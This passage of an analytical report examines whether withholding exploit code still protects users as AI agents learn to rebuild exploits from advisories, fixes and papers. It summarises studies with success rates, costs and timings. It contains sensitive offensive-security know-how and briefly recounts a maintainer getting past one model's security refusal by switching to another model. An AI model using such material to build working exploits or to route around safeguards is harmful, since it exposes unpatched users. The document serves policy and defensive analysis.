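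The 68% and 72% success rates show what the models could do with expert help. People chose the relevant code, ran the attempts, and in many cases judged whether an attack had worked before the model tried again, which a novice could not have done. The standard for success was also modest. For flaws in how a program handles database queries, an error from the database could be enough. That is closer to a crash proof of concept than to a working exploit, although in web software it often takes little work to get from one to the other, because a server that runs a harmless command for a stranger will usually run a harmful one too.

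The models may have memorized some of these flaws from their training data. Zhao and colleagues checked by giving them only a CVE number, and the resulting code did not match the real flaw. This is evidence against memorization but does not rule it out, since a full description could trigger recall where a number does not.

Both models are now old (GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025), so the percentages are best read as a record of what was possible then. The rise from one stage to the next will probably hold up better than any single figure. Even then, model fees for the whole study came to only about $40. Two public databases later accepted 23 of the generated programs, so these are now available to everyone.

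### Agents that read the source code

If the source code is public, a coding agent can look up the kind of facts that Zhao and colleagues collected by hand. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system built to do this. It starts from a catalogue entry, downloads the vulnerable version of the software, and gathers any advisory or fix it can find. It then installs the software, writes code that triggers the flaw, and writes a second program to check the result.

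Other groups have tried similar things with very different success. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested existing agents on 80 web flaws and found them weak. A few months later, much the same group reported far better results with its own agent, Cve2PoC, in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). When an attempt fails, Cve2PoC decides whether to repair the code or change the plan of attack. Shaikh's system, described in *FORGE* (2026), takes a shortcut by building a small application around the vulnerable component and attacking that instead of the original product.

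| Study | Flaws | What the agent had | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues, CVE-GENIE | 841, published June 2024 to May 2025 | Description, source code, and any public fix, advisory or PoC | Code that triggered the flaw and passed an automatic check | 51%, at $2.77 per flaw |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025, existing agents | 80 in web applications | Description and source code | Agent installed the software and triggered the flaw, as people confirmed | 22.5% at best, within three tries |
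| Liu and colleagues, 2026, Cve2PoC | 387 in JavaScript packages | Description, source code and a place to run attempts | The system's own checker, partly an AI model, judged that the code triggered the flaw | 82.9% |
| The same | 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | The same, with the software already installed | The same | 54.3% |
| Shaikh, FORGE | 603 from CVE-GENIE's set | Public information about the flaw, and a small application containing it | An AI model judged that the agent had at least triggered the flaw | 67.8%, at $1.50 per flaw |

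The last column is not a fair ranking of these systems, because much of the spread comes from differences in their targets. A JavaScript package is a small piece of software that runs by itself, whereas a web service may need a database, several connected programs and user accounts before anyone can attack it. CVE-GENIE succeeded on 73% of flaws in libraries and frameworks, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. In the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, the best agent's success rate ranged from 63% for a type of flaw found in JavaScript libraries to zero for attacks on databases.

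That study also suggests knowing where a flaw is may not be enough to exploit it. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave each agent a running copy of the software and the exact line at fault. The best agent wrote code that ran without errors in 70% of cases, but that code triggered the flaw in only 21%. It often failed because the agent had not put the application into the state the attack required.

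Logging in was part of the difficulty. For 12 database flaws, the same researchers varied what they told the agent about logging in. The best combination of agent and model triggered eight of the flaws when it had a ready-made login token, six when the researchers asked it to log in by itself, and one when they said nothing about it. The flaws were identical and the source code was available throughout, so most of the difference came from what the agent was given or told about logging in. An outsider attacking a real company's website may well be in the same position as the agent that was told nothing, whether or not someone has published the exploit.

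These agents could not use a web browser, and they ran on models from the first half of 2025, so current agents should handle logins and installation better. But the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that can write an exploit can also use it on a real system.

The more impressive figures also depend on generous tests. Shaikh's system designed its small applications to make the flaw easy to reach, and he excluded one of the harder classes, memory flaws in C and C++ programs. Once an application was running, the agent triggered the flaw 96.5% of the time. This shows that the flaw is real and that a model understands it, but it is weaker evidence about software as companies run it. Cve2PoC's checker accepted certain success messages printed by the generated code, so some of its successes may be false. Many of its test flaws were also several years old, so the model may have seen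 published exploits for them in training. CVE-GENIE avoided that problem by using only flaws published after its models' training data ended.

### How much the missing code slowed CVE-GENIE

Ullah and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much withholding exploit code hinders a system like theirs. About half of the 841 flaws had no PoC in the advisory. The paper gives separate results, with and without a public PoC, for the 25 most common types of flaw, which cover 590 cases. Across these types, the system succeeded on 178 of 319 flaws with a public PoC (56%) and 117 of 271 without one (43%), so its success rate was about a quarter lower without public code. Flaws with public code may differ from the rest in other ways, but the estimate suggests that withholding code makes such a system modestly less successful and does not stop it.

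Ullah and colleagues write that 231 of the 428 flaws they reproduced had no public PoC, but that figure may be wrong. It would mean that, among the less common types of flaw, the system succeeded on about 80% of those without a PoC and under 20% of those with one, which would be very odd. They may have swapped the totals for flaws with and without a PoC, in which case the number is 197. On either count, the system produced code that triggered roughly 200 flaws for which no such code was public.

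The team also tested CVE-GENIE with less information on 15 flaws it could reliably reproduce when given everything. It reproduced 11 without the advisory or any PoC, 10 without the fix, and nine with only the description and the source code. The team chose these flaws because they were easy, so removing information would probably reduce success more on harder ones.

For one of the flaws, CVE-GENIE needed nine minutes and $0.67 when given the description and the fix. With only the description, it failed once and succeeded on a second run, taking 20 minutes and $4.50 in total. Withholding the fix therefore added 11 minutes and about four dollars. For comparison, Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or almost ten hours for each.

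Withholding code still had some value here because, as with the AI worm, the system around the model took work to build. OpenAI's o3 model, working as a single agent with the same tools, reproduced none of the 15 flaws. But Ullah and colleagues published CVE-GENIE's source code, as is usual for such research, so others don't have to rebuild it.

Cve2PoC also works with small models. In Liu and colleagues' test on a sample of 100 JavaScript flaws, it succeeded on 77% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and on 66% and 68% with two small open-weight models running on a single workstation. The small models took about 10 and 17 minutes per flaw, compared with less than two minutes for GPT-5.2.

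All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are more capable. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on two benchmarks that require a working exploit for a known flaw, a stricter standard than triggering the flaw. Without the safeguards that apply in normal use, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model for this work, scored 78.5% and 30.3%. Old flaws in the training data may have raised the scores, so OpenAI built a new test from flaws published between June and August 2026. Astra's lower score on ExploitGym shows that some exploits are still difficult for it.

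### The cohttp case

Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, argues that an attacker now needs less information than a catalogue entry's description of a flaw. He helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml, and his note of 22 August 2026 describes how he dealt with a flaw in it.

The week before, he had received a private report from someone who had found the flaw with Anthropic's Claude Fable model. Before studying the report in detail, he pointed an AI agent at the affected code and asked it to look for a general kind of problem. Claude Fable refused because of its security safeguards. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro ran the search and found several related flaws. His agent also took under a minute to write an exploit for a server on his own machine.

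He then opened the proposed fix to public review. Review normally takes a few days, and he would expect to release the fix within a week or two. Within about ten minutes, however, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He released the fix on 22 August and concluded that embargoes no longer provide extra time, because an agent needs only a rough idea of where to look.

Madhavapeddy had a more specific hint than most rumours provide, though. He knew that the flaw existed, which library it was in and which code to examine. He also had the experience to recognise a real result. A stranger who heard only that "something is wrong with cohttp" would have had to search more widely and might have given up.

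The requests to his website are weaker evidence than his own experiment. They arrived after the fix was public, so at most they show how fast somebody reacted to it, not that anyone had acted on a rumour. Automated scanners also try familiar attacks on websites all the time, so a match on one server could be a coincidence. He reports probes, not a successful break-in. The flaw was also of a well-known kind, and an AI model had already found it once, so this one case cannot show how often a hint would be enough for a flaw as difficult as BlueKeep.

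Madhavapeddy compares his experience with a 2024 result that is still widely quoted. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 against 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE description and one (7%) when it did not. The sample is small, and Zhao and colleagues object that Fang's team did not explain how it chose the flaws or publish its prompts, which makes the result hard to check.

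The 87% seems hard to reconcile with the 8% that Zhao and colleagues found when they gave models of about the same age only descriptions. The results differ partly because Fang's agent could act on its target and respond to what happened, while the models in the later study had to answer without interacting with a target. The choice of flaws probably explains some of the remaining difference.

The 7% may be the more important number for anyone deciding what to publish. Without a description, the agent had to find the flaw before it could exploit it, and in 2024 it almost never could. Keeping the description private would then have protected nearly everything. But a person using an AI model found the cohttp flaw without any advisory. As models get better at finding flaws, withholding both the description and the code protects less.

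### Research papers with pseudocode

A research paper usually reveals more than an advisory does. Its authors want other scientists to understand and repeat the work, so they explain each step, and pseudocode puts the steps in order. Someone who wants the program therefore already has most of the design. But papers also omit a good deal by accident, because experts take certain settings and small tricks for granted. *What Papers Don't Tell You* calls this tacit knowledge, and its 2026 benchmark tests whether agents can recover it by measuring how far the rebuilt program's performance falls short of the original's.

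Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning papers, because a computer can run the rebuilt program and compare the results. In the best-known test, PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference without the authors' code. The agent earns marks for meeting a detailed list of requirements that the papers' authors helped write. When Starace and colleagues introduced PaperBench in 2025, the best agent they tested earned about 21% of the marks.

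That figure predates most of the systems described above, so it is weak evidence about current agents. In CORE-Bench, by contrast, agents receive the original code and only have to run it and reproduce the published results. *RECLAIM* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports that recent models have effectively solved that task. Agents nearly mastered the easier task first, as one would expect if writing the missing code was still a real obstacle.

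*RECLAIM* tests whether an agent can follow a paper's stated method on unfamiliar equipment and reach the reported number. In part of the test, the agent must write the program itself. *RECLAIM* points out that a benchmark made only from papers with working code cannot show what happens with papers that lack it. Papers without code may be vaguer or have results that are harder to repeat.

This matters for security research because researchers generally had no reason to withhold details from the papers in these benchmarks. A researcher worried about misuse can remove the settings and steps that matter most, as the worm team tried to do. An agent that can rebuild code from an ordinary paper may fail on a carefully redacted one.

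But in another respect the benchmarks are too strict, because they require a faithful copy of the original, sometimes down to the published numbers. A criminal who reads a paper about a hacking agent wants one that works, whether or not it matches the original. If the redacted part is a clever way of doing an ordinary job, a coding agent can substitute a different method. Redaction works better when the missing part is the discovery itself and has no standard substitute. Pseudocode, however, often includes the discovery and omits only the ordinary parts, which coding agents supply best.

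### Why automatic checking matters

Agents complete missing code most easily when a computer can check the result. The agent can then keep trying by itself, and the user needs only money and patience. When checking takes an expert, the need for that skill is still an obstacle, even though the model writes all the code.

Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of working. With a reliable check, the agent can make n attempts and keep one that passes. If the attempts are independent, its chance of success is

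1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, 20 attempts give an 88% chance that at least one works. Without a way to check them, the user has 20 programs, of which perhaps two work, and can't tell which.

An agent's attempts are not fully independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, the most successful agent solved 10% of the flaws on its first try and 22.5% within three, whereas independent tries would have solved about 27%. Ullah and colleagues found that repeated runs of CVE-GENIE produced no further successes after about the seventh. More tries help a good deal up to that point, but they do not make up for knowledge the agent lacks.

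Agents benefit more from feedback on why an attempt failed than from simply trying again. When Ullah and colleagues removed the feedback from CVE-GENIE, its successes on the 15 easy flaws fell from 15 to five. When Liu and colleagues replaced Cve2PoC's diagnosis of failures with plain retries, its success rate fell from 82.9% to 59.7%.

A poor check can be worse than none. Some of the agents Ullah and colleagues tried built a simplified imitation of the target and attacked that, or installed the wrong version of the software, so the researchers added other AI agents to review the work. Without these reviewers, genuine successes on the 15 flaws fell to eight and false ones rose sharply. An attacker has a simpler test, which is to try the attack on a real target and see whether it works. But failed attempts may alert the target's owner, so an attacker who wants to practise unseen needs a private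 copy.

Video game reconstruction shows how much AI agents can do when they can check their work almost perfectly. Publishers sell the finished game but keep its source code, and volunteers used to spend years reconstructing the code of a single title. By October 2026 hobbyists were doing this work with AI. On 15 October the site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reported that month in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, also from October 2026, attributes the agents' success to their ability to check their results automatically against the original.

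The publishers had released no pseudocode and no description of how the games worked, withholding far more than a typical security researcher does. But the finished games were enough for an agent to rebuild the code, because it could keep comparing its own version with the original.

Many dual-use releases include a check of this kind, though often their authors didn't think of it as one. If a flaw is in software that anyone can download, readers can test their code against the vulnerable program itself. A published fix also gives them a corrected version to compare with the vulnerable one, and experiments with browsers and Windows start from that comparison. If a machine-learning paper reports its score on a public dataset, readers can compare their own version's score with it.

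The worm team faces the same difficulty. Anyone trying to rebuild its withheld agent could run each version on the test network that the team plans to release, then compare the results with the published ones. Releasing the network may still be worthwhile, since defenders have few realistic places to practise. But a team deciding what to redact should take into account that the test network and published scores would make the withheld agent easier to rebuild.

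## Turning a published fix into a working exploit

The fix for a flaw usually becomes public even when the exploit does not. Researchers can therefore test withholding fairly directly by giving an AI model the fix but not the exploit, and timing how long the model takes to write one. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating exploits from fixes, surveyed catalogued flaws and found that people often publish a fix without a detailed report.

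Anthropic and the research group Epoch AI each ran a test of this kind in 2026. In both, a strong model could often write the missing exploit within hours or days, for one or two thousand dollars. But Anthropic's best model failed on more than half of the flaws it tried, and specialists had done preparatory work for both tests.

### Firefox fixes with the source code

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic used 18 fixes to SpiderMonkey, the part of the Firefox browser that runs the programs inside web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shipped the fixes in February and March 2026. The team chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates by itself and the user only has to restart it. The team reasoned that if attackers could beat Firefox's update schedule, they could beat most others.

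For each flaw, the team gave the model the lines of code Mozilla had changed, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The team withheld the advisory, the private bug report, and the code that the person reporting the flaw had used to trigger it. It also removed the regression test, a short program developers add to check that a flaw has not returned, because the test can reveal much of the answer. The model worked in an isolated environment without internet access.

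In most respects, then, the model had less to work with than a real attacker. Its one advantage was that the team had already picked out the changes that repaired security flaws. An attacker would have to find those among many ordinary changes in Mozilla's public code.

Each of six models had three tries at writing code that crashed the old engine but not the repaired one. A crash in only the old engine confirmed that the code had hit the right flaw. For each flaw it hit, the model got three more tries to turn the crash into a working exploit. To pass, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that a web page's code cannot normally reach, and fail on the repaired engine.

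The results for the two best models, together with those from a similar test on Windows, were as follows.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: flaws crashed, of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: flaws crashed, of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: exploits giving full control | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each wrote one Firefox exploit, and the remaining two models wrote none. Opus 4.5, the oldest model with a reported crash count, crashed only two of the 18. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for these tests, and it had not made Mythos Preview generally available.

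Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and its first working exploit in just under an hour. It finished all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla shipped the fixes in the study to users a median of 19 days after publishing them.

The times are for the fastest of the three tries at each stage and are counted as if all the attempts ran at once. Thirteen crashes came within 40 minutes, which would be impossible one after another if the quickest took 12 minutes. The 12 hours is therefore the time the slowest of the eight exploits took, and the total computing time was much greater. This seems a fair way to measure delay, since an attacker with enough money can also run many attempts at once.

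The team also repeated the crash test 50 times per flaw with three of the models. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one. Consistency matters to an attacker who is paying for each attempt and doesn't know in advance which flaws the model will succeed on.

These abilities were new. Earlier in 2026, Opus 4.6 had made hundreds of attempts to turn dozens of Firefox flaws into exploits and succeeded in only two cases, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

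### Windows fixes without the source code

Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so anyone studying a fix has to work from the finished program, which lacks the names and structure that make source code readable. This used to add a lot of specialised work. Xiao and colleagues tested how much of that work remained, using 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft fixed these flaws in January and February 2026, after the training data for all the tested models ended.

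The models received what an attacker could have had on the day of the fix: the old and new programs, Microsoft's public list of function names, a rough reconstruction of the source code, a comparison of the two versions, and Microsoft's short advisory. They could test their code on a running copy of Windows, which the team had set up to crash immediately on a memory error. All 21 flaws were of a type that lets someone who can already run programs as an ordinary user take full control of the machine. To verify each exploit, the team rebuilt the model's code, ran it as an ordinary user on a fresh machine, and checked whether the user gained the highest level of access. An AI grader then looked for cheating and for exploits that relied on a different flaw.

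Mythos Preview caused a crash using its first flaw in 31 minutes and had done so with each of the 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in model fees. Its eight full exploits cost $15,700, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. No other model gained full control. Opus 4.8 built several of the parts it needed but could not combine them.

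That comes to about $120 for each crash and nearly $2,000 for each full exploit. Most of the cost was therefore in getting from a crash to control. A researcher who publishes only a crash proof of concept leaves that work to the attacker.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered crashes using 13 of those 14, and it gained full control through one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category. Companies use these ratings to decide which fixes can wait, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to recalibrate them because they reflect what human researchers find difficult. The 13 crashes alone don't prove the ratings wrong, since a crash is not exploitation. But a rating of "unlikely" is partly an estimate of how hard an exploit is to write, and it will understate the risk if that estimate is based on human effort.

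### The distance from a crash to control

In 2008 Errata Security objected that software from a team led by David Brumley, which turned a fix into a crash, had automated the quickest part of writing an exploit. Brumley has since helped build *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test that measures the rest. It gives AI models 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome. For each one, the model receives the fix and a short description but no code that triggers the flaw. The test checks for 16 separate achievements, from running the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice.

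In May 2026, the eight publicly available models tested in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw and often crashed the engine. Only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, managed to run its own code, on a single flaw and only with OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 21 when counting a version of the test that gave the model reminders about its remaining budget.

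Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit against the deployed version of V8, even if the flaw is already publicly known. The prize gives some idea of what this work was worth when people did it.

Cheng and colleagues also report results from ExploitGym, in which models start with code that triggers a flaw. Within two hours, and with some of the usual defences turned off, Mythos Preview turned 157 of 898 flaws into exploits, and Opus 4.6 turned 15. So even with the triggering code, both models usually failed to produce an exploit in the time allowed. In another 69 cases, however, Mythos Preview got in through a different flaw from the one the researchers had given it. An attacker would count these as successes, but the benchmark did not count them as full ones.

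In the spring of 2026, therefore, a researcher who published a crash but withheld the exploit was still keeping something valuable from almost everyone. That changed quickly. GPT-6 Astra has since earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, although it still failed more than half of ExploitGym's tasks.

Crashes have become cheap to produce, even with models that anyone can download. *a year to fix security* (jyn.dev) reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which the model is given source code and a description and mainly has to cause a crash. *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (Anyday Security, 2026) reports that the same model, given only the advisory and the fix, achieved at least a crash on more than 200 flaws in harder targets, namely browsers and operating systems, at a median cost of $25.42. Anyday runs a service that supplies exploits to defenders,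 so it has an interest in making missing exploits sound easy to replace. It also does not say how many of the 200 were working exploits, so its figure is better compared with the $120 that Mythos Preview spent on each Windows crash than with the $2,000 for full control.

### An attack on the whole browser

Anthropic tested the exploits against Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox that contains it in the real browser. The sandbox is a restricted process that limits what an attacker can reach after taking over the engine. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker needs to combine several flaws to get through both layers. Mythos Preview's eight Firefox exploits would have given an attacker a good start, but they probably would not have been enough to reach a user's files.

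In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an Epoch AI experiment in which they and four colleagues set GLM 5.3 to attack complete Firefox releases. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The same access could expose saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

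Mozilla withholds exploit code and also makes its security fixes harder to identify. It publishes the fixes in its source code before shipping them, but describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German trade report on the experiment. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) note in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla also keeps the related bug reports private until most users have updated. GLM 5.3 therefore had to find the security fixes itself. The team gave it the browser, some simple tools, the information public on the day of each release, and an opening instruction to look for fixes that users did not yet have, then left it to work alone.

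It succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attempt could run for up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Model fees were about $1,000 per release.

This fills two gaps in Anthropic's test, since the model attacked the full browser and wasn't told which changes mattered. The harder task was also given to a model that anyone can download, about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public.

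But for the most recent versions of Firefox, the attack also needed a flaw that nobody had published. With only the published flaw, the model could read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections kept it from the file. The unpublished flaw got it past those protections, and KIberblick reports that the model found that flaw again in every attempt.

The experiment is weaker evidence about fixes because every attack on the recent versions used the same unpublished flaw, so those successes are not independent. They show that the model could reliably turn a new fix into a working exploit while that flaw remained in the browser. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the 27 October release. They expect similar attacks to be considerably harder from then on, but they have not established whether the method still works.

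The same fact is discouraging for anyone who relies on withholding, though, because the model found the missing piece without a publication. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a larger example, a November 2026 run of a system that looks for unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. The system found 948 that let an ordinary user take full control, and it wrote working exploits for them at roughly $1,280 per flaw, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. It had no fixes to start from, yet the cost was lower than the nearly $2,000 per exploit that Mythos Preview had needed five months earlier on Windows, where it did start from the fix. The comparison is loose, because Linux is open source and OpenAI used a newer, unreleased model. Still, it suggests that a fix saves the strongest models less work than it used to.

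Epoch's $1,000 also leaves out most of what the team spent. Its Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in model fees, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the attack environment. Spread over six releases, that is at least $17,000 each. Some of the money went on recreating what was public on past dates, which a criminal attacking today's browser wouldn't need to do. A criminal would still have to learn what instructions and tools the model needs, and would probably waste money in the process. After that, the cost of attacking one more release would fall towards $1,000, both for the criminal and for anyone they shared the setup with.

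The team also spent around $100,000 on Chrome but never got a comparable result. It does not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The attempts do show that the same model, on a similar budget, can produce an exploit for one browser and not for another. ExploitBench's results on V8 do not conflict with this, because V8 is only one part of Chrome, just as SpiderMonkey is only one part of Firefox.

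### How long users are exposed

The table below puts these times into the exposure formula to illustrate what they mean for users. D is again the time until a user has the fix, and W is the time an attacker needs to write the exploit, both counted from the day the fix becomes public. The table mixes different models, targets and test conditions.

| Situation | D | W | Exposure | Protection from withholding |
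|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox in early 2026, expert who needs a month | 19 days | 30 days | None | 19 days |
| The same, expert team that needs a week | 19 days | 7 days | 12 days | 7 days |
| The same, Mythos Preview's fastest exploit | 19 days | 1 hour | Almost 19 days | 1 hour |
| Firefox with weekly releases, GLM 5.3 at its time limit | 7 days | 2 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| The same, GLM 5.3's fastest attack | 7 days | 12 hours | 6.5 days | 12 hours |
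| Windows machine that restarts on day 11, slowest of the eight exploits | 11 days | 6 hours | 10.75 days | 6 hours |

If an exploit takes a month of expert work, withholding it protects every user who updates within a 19-day gap. If it takes an hour, users are exposed for nearly the whole gap. The difference is smaller if experts were already fast. McAfee had a working BlueKeep exploit a week after the fix, so withholding would have protected users from a team like that for only seven of the 19 days. AI therefore removed a lot of protection against people who could not have hired such a team, but less against those who could.

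Once W is down to a few hours, exposure is almost equal to D. A model that writes the exploit in ten minutes instead of an hour then hardly matters, because it removes only 50 minutes of protection. Each day taken off D reduces exposure by about a day. With a one-hour exploit, shortening the gap from 19 days to a week cuts exposure by 12 days, which is why both studies urge software makers to ship fixes faster.

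The weekly rows assume that a fix waits the full seven days. If fixes became public evenly through the week and each went into the next release, the average wait would be 3.5 days, and an exploit that took two days to build would leave users exposed for about 1.8 days on average. In practice, some fixes go into a test version of the browser first, so users wait longer for them. All the Firefox rows also count exposure only until the release, although a user who does not restart the browser remains exposed.

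Microsoft publishes and ships a fix on the same day, so the delay in the Windows row comes from installation instead. Xiao and colleagues use the timetable of Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates company computers. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of machines and 11 days to require them to restart, which Xiao and colleagues consider fast. Many companies take longer, according to Axios, because they test fixes to avoid breaking their systems and because installing some fixes means stopping work.

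The table also includes only successful attacks. Mythos Preview produced no exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws or 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, so for those W was longer than the experiment allowed. Withholding the exploit for a particular flaw may therefore give much more than an hour of protection. But the limit was three tries, each with a fixed budget, and a patient attacker might have got further.

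An attacker often doesn't care which flaw works, however. The Firefox results suggest roughly a 44% chance of an exploit for any one fix. If five such fixes became public together and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one exploit would be

1 − (1 − 0.44)⁵ ≈ 94%.

The real figure would probably be lower, because flaws that are hard for a model tend to be hard for the same reasons. But researchers decide flaw by flaw whether to withhold working code, while an attacker can choose the easiest flaw in the batch. Users therefore gain little from the model failing to exploit one flaw if it can exploit another.

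### From an exploit to an attack

Xiao and colleagues point out that an exploit is only part of an attack. The attacker also has to find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. A malicious web page is useless until people with the old browser visit it, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. None of the models in Anthropic's test had to do any of this.

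A real attack also needs an exploit that works dependably. Anthropic counted a flaw as exploited if one of three tries produced an exploit that passed its checks, but an attacker may get only one chance at a target. The researchers who wrote Metasploit's BlueKeep exploit spent months on this kind of problem. Models can sometimes solve it. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, the co-author of ExploitBench, had discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complex.

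There is less support for the claim that this work no longer takes any skill. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator without specialised expertise could turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their experiment did not test this, because specialists chose the flaws, prepared the material, built the test machines and wrote the programs that checked each result. For Windows, they also ran about two hours of preparatory analysis that the reported times leave out. Ament and colleagues designed their setup to resemble that of an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they too were skilled researchers, and they had a large budget for mistakes. The two studies do support the claim that once someone has built a suitable setup, it needs very little human help to produce exploits from new fixes. Criminals appear to see the value of this, as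 Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google has found an AI framework designed for this purpose.

The remaining steps can also go quickly. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ezra and Zhang (2026) relay the security company GreyNoise's account of an attack on print-management software. On 31 August 2026, one operator used a few hundred agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack two flaws that had become public four days earlier. In under four hours, the agents built a test laboratory, wrote the exploits, obtained a list of targets and broke into the first victim. In 2019, criminals took 47 days to start using BlueKeep after Metasploit released a free exploit for it. BlueKeep was probably the harder flaw to use, though, and nobody has said how skilled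 the August operator was. The case shows that the later steps can take little time, but not who could direct them.

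## Who can now finish the code, and which models will do it

People who withhold code assume that most of those who would misuse a result can't write the missing part and can't get it from anyone else. The Firefox and Windows experiments are weak evidence on both points, because skilled researchers ran them and Anthropic switched off its models' safeguards for its own tests. A beginner might get much less from the same model, and the models available to beginners might refuse to help.

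### People with and without an AI assistant

Measuring uplift requires giving the same tasks to people with and without AI. Few researchers have done this for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the main trial from the research organisation RAND. In the trial, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Some participants were novices, and others had a technical background.

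On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The differences were generally not statistically significant.

A trial of this size could easily miss a large effect. If there were as many novices as technical participants, each comparison was between two groups of about 39 people, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The true benefit for novices could therefore be zero or about twice as large as measured. The trial also had an eight-hour time limit, while a determined criminal can keep trying for weeks.

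AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them through every later step. If so, the result is mildly encouraging for researchers who withhold exploits, since writing the exploit is usually one of the harder steps.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they compare only the people who finished. AI may have helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, in which case the finishers with AI and those without it were no longer alike.

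Smaller or less controlled studies leave it unclear who benefits most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day hacking contest run by the company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, but less-skilled teams did worse, the reverse of the pattern in the RAND trial. However, teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box also sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that beginners still need skills.

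*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer to cybersecurity contests, who was already a skilled IT professional. It suggests that AI can help a beginner plan an approach early on, but a study of one person cannot show how common that is. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that non-experts got better at recognising phishing messages and network intrusions with AI's help. Those tasks only required classification, whereas rebuilding an exploit requires producing code that works on a real target.

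### When an agent does the whole task

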